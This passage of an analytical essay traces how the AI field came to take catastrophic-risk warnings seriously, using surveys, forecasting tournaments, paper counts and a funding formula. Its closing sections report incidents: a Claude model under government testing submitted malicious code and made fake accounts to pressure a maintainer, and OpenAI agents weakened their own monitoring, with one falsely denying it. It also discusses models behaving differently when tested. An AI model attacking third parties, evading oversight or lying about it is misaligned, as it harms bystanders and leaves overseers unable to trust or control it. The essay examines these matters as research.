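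Field concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Respondents who knew the safety literature were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the link was weak. The correlation for instrumental convergence was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The experts also had gaps in their knowledge of other subjects, as 43% knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine learning theory.

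Field also ran an experiment whose result counts against his explanation. Each person read a short text, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and a news article that mentioned no catastrophe. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. The experiment could have missed a modest effect, though, because a short extract is a weak test of an argument and only 87 people got past this stage.

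His most useful result is that researchers can doubt a warning and still think it is worth pursuing. In his sample, 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

### Hinton, the extinction statement and Bletchley

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes him calling the possibility that digital intelligence will replace people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computing's highest prize with Hinton and Yann LeCun, also began warning of catastrophe. LeCun continued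 to think the risk was close to zero.

Later that month Hinton and Bengio signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too.

Ng answered within about a week in a letter to his readers, *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!* (2023). He still could not see how AI would cause extinction, and he quoted Chris Manning, a Stanford computer scientist, who said that a quiet majority of the field did not share the fear. Ng's opinion had barely changed since 2015, when he answered the warning with a joke. But he respected several of the signatories and felt an ethical responsibility to make sure he understood them, so this time he arranged to talk to people who took the risk seriously.

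Governments responded to the warnings sooner than Ng did. In November 2023 Britain held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and other countries followed.

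These institutes gave the subject permanent staff and some access to companies' models. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still studies loss of control. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

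The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. Around 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, and 30 countries nominated members of its advisory panel. That edition reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. It also said that existing systems could not cause it. The second edition, in February 2026, said the same of newer systems but added that they were improving in relevant ways, such as working for longer without supervision.

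The report mostly records disagreement on this point, although its chairman had already warned of extinction. In 2009 the AAAI panel had wanted to tell the public that the risk was low, but in 2025 a much larger and more official group would not say so.

### Counting the papers

Papers show what researchers spend their time on, which a survey may not. In November 2026 Silva published a count of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Silva used a language model to classify, from each title and abstract, whether the paper was mainly about safety, defined narrowly as making highly capable systems aligned, understandable or secure.

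Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5% of the total) in 2020 to 160 (1.5%) in 2023, 580 (4.0%) in 2024 and 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. In 2025 they overtook papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Language models make mistakes when they sort papers by topic. A human checked 131 of the labels that a second model disputed and agreed with the study in 96 cases. Errors on that scale could not produce the thirteenfold rise in safety papers' share.

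Using a wider definition, Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 609 that mixed safety with ethics, out of about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics, so the growth of safety research did little to bring the two groups together. Silva mainly objects that safety researchers ignore harms to Black people in particular, and none of the 2,182 safety papers in that count named Black communities in its abstract.

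AI safety research has grown, but much of the growth is only loosely connected to the original warning. Nearly three-quarters of Silva's safety papers were about interpreting what happens inside models, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as people want. Companies need all of this work to sell a reliable chatbot. Only 28 papers in six years were mainly about AI systems that scheme against their users, ways to control such systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. That number understates the work on these subjects, because AI companies and nonprofits publish much of theirs outside conferences. Still, Silva's count is better evidence that researchers took up the problems in *Concrete Problems* than that they accepted the reasons for worrying about them.

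### Why the field changed

New arguments can't explain most of the change. Good had stated the central idea in 1965, and Bostrom had given it in detail by 2014, yet there were only 34 safety papers in 2020. How people presented the argument probably mattered more. Support for safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and mid-2022, a period that began with *Concrete Problems*, while the median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5%. This is consistent with researchers finding the problems interesting and tractable without becoming more frightened, but the surveys did not ask for reasons, so it is only an inference.

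That rise happened before ChatGPT and before Hinton left Google, so the prominent converts can't explain it. They also didn't make the average researcher more pessimistic, since the 2023 survey, conducted five months after the extinction statement, found slightly less concern than in 2022. They seem to have had more influence on governments. Ministers, who can't judge a technical argument for themselves, can still notice when two of the field's most respected scientists say they are afraid. The Bletchley summit took place five months after the statement.

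Both the converts and their colleagues cited what AI systems could do as a reason for the change in views. According to Selman's slides, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds in the five years after the panel, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear. Hinton gave a similar reason in 2023. Better systems also gave researchers something to examine. In 2009 a machine that cheated to get its reward was mostly a thought experiment, but by 2016 an AI system had done this in a boat-racing game by going round in circles. After 2022 anyone with an internet connection could make a chatbot misbehave, and the number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024.

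This explanation fits poorly with researchers' forecasts. Support for safety research grew most between 2016 and 2022, but the date by which they gave human-level machines an even chance of existing moved only from 2061 to 2060. Progress in AI may have made the problems seem more real to them without making the most powerful machines seem closer.

Funding affected who could act on these views. Musk's gift came in 2015, and Open Philanthropy, which later funded early work on mirror bacteria, became the largest charitable funder of AI safety and also paid for Grace's surveys. Silva thinks political and financial influence made safety the dominant way of assessing AI. Grants can produce papers, and so can companies that want well-behaved products. But money doesn't explain Hinton's warnings well, since he gave up a job at Google, and far more money went into building AI than into warning about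 it.

More capable AI systems therefore seem to have done the most to persuade researchers. The earlier work helped because, by the time AI systems began to misbehave in ways people could study, the small groups had already described the problem and *Concrete Problems* had put it in terms other researchers could use. The evidence doesn't show precisely how much each cause contributed, because after 2022 the better models, the famous converts and most of the money arrived at almost the same time.

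### The position in late 2026

By late 2026 leading AI companies were delaying models for safety reasons. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. Dario Amodei, who had led the work on *Concrete Problems*, now runs Anthropic. On 30 November he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

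The delays are short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. But even short delays are a change from 2009, when the field's senior researchers wanted to reassure the public and no leading company was holding back a product because it might be hard to control.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report does not show what share of the staff hold these views, and Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI. But these employees have seen models that university researchers have not. The large surveys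 of the wider field date from 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether other AI researchers have since become equally worried.

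## Whether the AI warnings earned engagement

By late 2026 the warning that people could lose control of AI had led to research programmes, government institutes and even some delays to new models. This response doesn't show that the warning deserved it, since Mbeki's government also gave AIDS deniers plenty of attention. Around 2014, when Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the warning deserved a small research programme and barely had one. The case for a large programme is much stronger now, although nobody has settled how likely a catastrophe is.

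### Attempts to agree on the probability

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has tried twice to get people who disagree about AI risk to persuade one another. From June to October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Williams counts 169 participants: 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the two groups had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither persuaded the other much.

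Events have since settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the scores. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who had worried less about extinction, underestimated it more. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average chance of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

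The scores don't show that the experts are also right about extinction, since someone can correctly predict how fast AI will improve and still be wrong about what it will do to people. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the people who scored best were no more or less worried about the long run than the others.

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for concern about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Pairs of opponents talked by video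 every two weeks and had to summarise each other's views.

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates. Three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

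Each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of this gap. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely, with medians close to 90% for AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would follow. The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

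The participants also looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and might change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find systems that could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. A few more years of evidence will probably not produce agreement.

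This kind of stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had taken part in such projects on other subjects reported that anyone's beliefs had changed. The disagreement also matters less for policy than it might seem from the numbers. One of the sceptics wrote that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".

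### The case in 2014

Even on a sceptic's estimate, the stakes in 2014 were high enough to justify engagement. A 0.12% chance of killing eight billion people comes to 9.6 million expected deaths. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) defends the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of serious accidents, roughly one per ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on the risk to accept from AI.

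A crank who predicts the end of the world would pass this test too. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that some of the field's leading scientists take them seriously. That answer was good in 2024 but would have been weaker in 2014, when Russell had only just spoken up, Hinton would not do so for another nine years, and nobody had yet run the surveys in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 5%.

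The claim was also hard to test in 2014. Researchers could analyse the argument and build toy examples, but no AI system was capable enough for them to learn much by testing whether it would deceive its makers. And the warning lacked most of what Šešelja and Weber call a programmatic character, a plan for continuing the research despite its problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* supplied such a plan in 2016.

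The people who gave the warning had a mixed record of responding to criticism. Yudkowsky had reversed his own early view that more intelligent machines would be safe, and the 2015 open letter asked for work that the field could recognise as research. But much of the argument took place on forums that few AI researchers read. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes AI professor David Krueger as saying that until quite recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". The mainstream had done little better, since AAAI's 2009 panel left out the people promoting the idea.

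Kitcher's formula, with the stakes added, gives a rough idea of how many researchers this case deserved. As before, take a field of 100 people, with *k* at 0.05 and a 60% chance that ordinary AI research achieves its aims. The chance that safety research pays off, *p*₂, is the chance that the danger is real multiplied by the chance that enough research would prevent it. For the danger, 0.12% and 20% are the final medians from the adversarial collaboration, and 5% comes from the surveys. All three are later than 2014, but nobody had better figures then. For the chance of preventing it, suppose 1%, because there was so little to study. This is a guess. The number of people to put on safety is then

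50 + 10 ln(*vp*₂ / 0.6),

where *v* is the value of preventing the catastrophe compared with the value of success in ordinary AI research. On the middle estimate, *p*₂ is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. If *v* is 100, *vp*₂ is 0.05, the logarithm is about −2.5, and the formula puts 25 people on safety.

| Chance that the danger is real | People on safety if *v* = 10 | If *v* = 100 | If *v* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
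| 0.12% | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 5% | 2 | 25 | 48 |
| 20% | 16 | 39 | 62 |

With *v* at 100, the answer ranges from 0 to 39 people, depending only on whose probability we use. These numbers are best read as percentages of the field, because applying the formula to 10,000 researchers with *k* still at 0.05 would split them almost in half on any of these estimates. The formula also ignores the possibility that ordinary AI research creates the danger, a concern that didn't arise for the chemists in Kitcher's example.

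A funder can't use a range this wide to decide how much to spend, but a small programme was easy to defend without it. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants came to about a fortieth of the price of the asteroid survey that astronomers had asked for in 1992. That was enough to pay people to work out which parts of the argument were testable. There was no comparable case for restricting AI research in 2014, because the restrictions would have cost a great deal and nobody could say which experiments were dangerous.

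### Distraction from present harms

Many critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how this could happen. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another on what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, they argue, surveillance, disinformation and lost jobs will get less attention. They agree that some research on extinction is worthwhile and don't want it to stop, but they object to comparing the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

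Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such warnings affect public opinion. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw items about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none. The items about the threat to humanity made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read those items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result was on the edge of statistical significance and did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest.

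This is good evidence that a few headlines don't crowd out other worries, but the critics are mainly concerned about legislators' time and researchers' careers. Silva's count of conference papers comes closer to measuring those effects. Safety's share of papers rose thirteenfold between 2020 and 2025, while research on racial harm largely stayed where it was. Three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers, published 55% of those that focused on race. In some of these papers, researchers found that filters meant to remove toxic language treat speakers of African American English unfairly. They presented this as an ethics problem, though it is a fault in a safety measure.

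Silva's figures do not show that safety took papers away from this work. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025 (about 0.24% to 0.34% of all papers), though they did not share in the boom. At the technical conferences, ethics as a whole had fallen to 4.2% of papers by 2025. Silva also points out that AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company must act on a risk, mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, though Nvidia's and Cohere's do address it.

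In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) checked each premise of the objection and found most of it unsupported. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, but ChatGPT is a better explanation for that than fear of extinction. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but readers can check these examples. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased text from training data, for example, may do little to prevent extinction.

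Critics therefore have a stronger case when they complain about the focus of new funding and company rules than when they say that older work has shrunk. Even if they are right, their objection concerns how much to spend on responding to the warning and gives no reason to think the warning false.

### Insularity and concentrated funding

Silva draws on a 2023 study by Ahmed and colleagues, who describe AI safety researchers as a community with shared beliefs and methods and overlapping funding that developed mainly outside universities. Transformer, a publication about AI, makes a similar criticism. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. The same small group of donors pays for much of the training of new researchers, and many of the people involved live and socialise together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Transformer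 discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder.

Such a group may mistake agreement among friends for evidence. Researchers quoted in Transformer compare studies of "scheming" AI with the work, fifty years ago, of scientists who convinced themselves that apes had learned language. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI wrote most of the papers on scheming. According to Krueger, safety researchers outside universities said they didn't publish at ordinary conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

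There is some evidence that the work goes unchecked. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment and found that none cited an outside replication, audit or attack on its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. With so few papers, the true share with outside checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie scored them alone. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that the technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than the others.

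Miller argues that consensus is impressive when it comes from people with different backgrounds and interests. Agreement among people who share a funder and a forum should therefore count for less than the same number of independent opinions. The opinions of Hinton and Bengio count for more because they built their reputations in mainstream AI and changed their minds late. The evidence about the risk also depends on that one funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended many of the worried participants.

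But insularity is a poor reason for mainstream scientists to stay away, because the work lacks outsiders who will try to prove it wrong. Prusiner's critics tried to disprove his claims about prions, and their experiments are a large part of why biologists now believe him.

### Company self-interest

Companies that sell AI have also warned that it could kill everyone, and critics have good reason to find this odd. An essay in Undark argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing the harms its products already do. The warning may also help sales, because it makes the product sound powerful. A company can also use the danger to justify going faster, by arguing that responsible people must build the technology before irresponsible ones do. The publication Transformer calls this "safety-washing". And a company that helps write the rules on catastrophic risk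 can favour ones that its smaller rivals can't afford to meet.

All of this may be true, and it is a good reason not to let companies judge their own safety. But it does not explain the warning, because Good published the idea in 1965 and Bostrom's book appeared before OpenAI existed. Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their dangers. AI companies show signs of doing the same. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

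The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in 2026 are weak evidence either way. They presumably cost the companies money, but they were short.

### Claims that nobody can test

Philosophers of science have long distrusted theories that can explain any result, and the AI warning can look like one. If a model behaves well, a believer can say that it is too weak to be dangerous yet or, if it is a stronger model, that it knows people are watching. Navaie, who takes the risk seriously, writes that an apparent pass on a safety test "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", meaning that the system is only pretending to share its makers' aims, and on that reasoning no safety test could reassure anyone.

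Nobody can safely test the whole claim, but researchers can test parts of it, as physicists did with colliders and biologists did with mirror bacteria. They can check whether AI systems cheat on their goals, deceive their evaluators or interfere with attempts to stop them. They can also look inside a model for signs that it distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

The worried participants in the adversarial collaboration went further and named a result that would count against them, saying they would be less concerned if, by 2030, evaluators still hadn't found systems that could copy themselves and avoid shutdown. Duesberg also named the evidence that would refute him, then rejected it when it arrived, so it will matter whether the participants accept this result if it comes.

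### AI as normal technology

The leading alternative to the warning is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI will change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Laboratories may improve their models quickly, but hospitals, banks and factories take decades to reorganise around a new technology, and they are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that a more intelligent system would automatically gain power. People can limit its access, monitor and audit it, and build in ways to stop it, as they do with other dangerous machinery.

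In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is above zero. They don't think governments should base policy on guessed probabilities. They prefer measures that would help in many possible futures, such as better cyber defences, and they oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies.

This is a more serious challenge than the claim that AI is hype, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that progress is rapid and explain why it need not lead to disaster. Their view is also compatible with a good deal of safety research. They want governments to fund work that reduces uncertainty about the risks, and they rely on ways to monitor and stop AI systems that someone has to develop. They disagree with the people giving the warning mainly about whether such controls will keep working as AI improves,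 and recent tests are directly relevant to that question.

### The evidence by late 2026

In 2014 Bostrom warned that an AI system could understand what people wanted and still pursue something else, and that it might behave well while people were testing it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the sceptics, told *El País* in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values.

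No superintelligent system was available in 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute unexpectedly got to study the question with a weaker one. In July, it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

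*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes what happened when the institute replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when investigators asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

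This supports Bostrom's first claim, since the model could recognise the harm and caused it anyway. The result for newer models fits his second claim, but it also fits the more reassuring explanation that Anthropic had trained them better. The incident doesn't show that the model had any lasting goal of its own, since it was carrying out a hacking exercise and may have taken it much too far.

OpenAI has had the same difficulty explaining its own cases. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that agents twice treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems watching them, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The motive matters less to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument than the interference itself, because monitoring is one of the controls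 that are supposed to keep AI normal. However, people noticed the interference, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR (October 2026) gave its best guess that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models had been low as of July. It reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because it trusted the company's safeguards or training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

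Both sides can cite this verdict, but it depends on AI capabilities, which are changing quickly. METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. These are largely software tasks, and an AI that can do them can't necessarily cause a catastrophe. Still, a judgement of low risk that depends on models being weak needs to be rechecked often.

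METR's doubts about detection also weaken one of the sceptics' best arguments. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people would get plenty of notice, because AI would need humans until machines ran the mines, power stations and chip factories. They called each step towards such an economy a checkpoint at which people could intervene. That economy is still a long way off, so they have been right on this point so far. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system might manipulate people into helping it past the later checkpoints. A more immediate problem is that people can use a checkpoint only if they know they have reached it, which is harder to tell if models behave differently when tested.

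The claim has become much easier to test since 2014. The institute could rerun its scenario with one fact changed and see whether the model behaved differently, which was impossible when the argument concerned hypothetical machines. The people giving the warning have also moved closer to the field's standards by publishing far more papers at its leading conferences, though outside checks of their results still seem rare.

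Better opportunities for research change the formula's results. Suppose the chance that enough research would prevent a real danger has risen from 1% to 10%, which is again a guess. With *v* at 100, the formula gives 11 people in 100 working on safety if we use the sceptics' probability, 48 if we use the surveys' and 62 if we use the worried group's. If *k* were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the three results would be 0, 41 and 100.

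Safety papers made up 6.4% of Silva's total in 2025. Even at the sceptics' probability, that share is too small if preventing the catastrophe is worth 100 times as much as success in ordinary AI research, though it is too large if preventing it is worth only ten times as much. At the surveys' 5%, the share is too small in both cases. Few of those papers were about the catastrophe itself, so the share of conference research aimed at it was smaller still.
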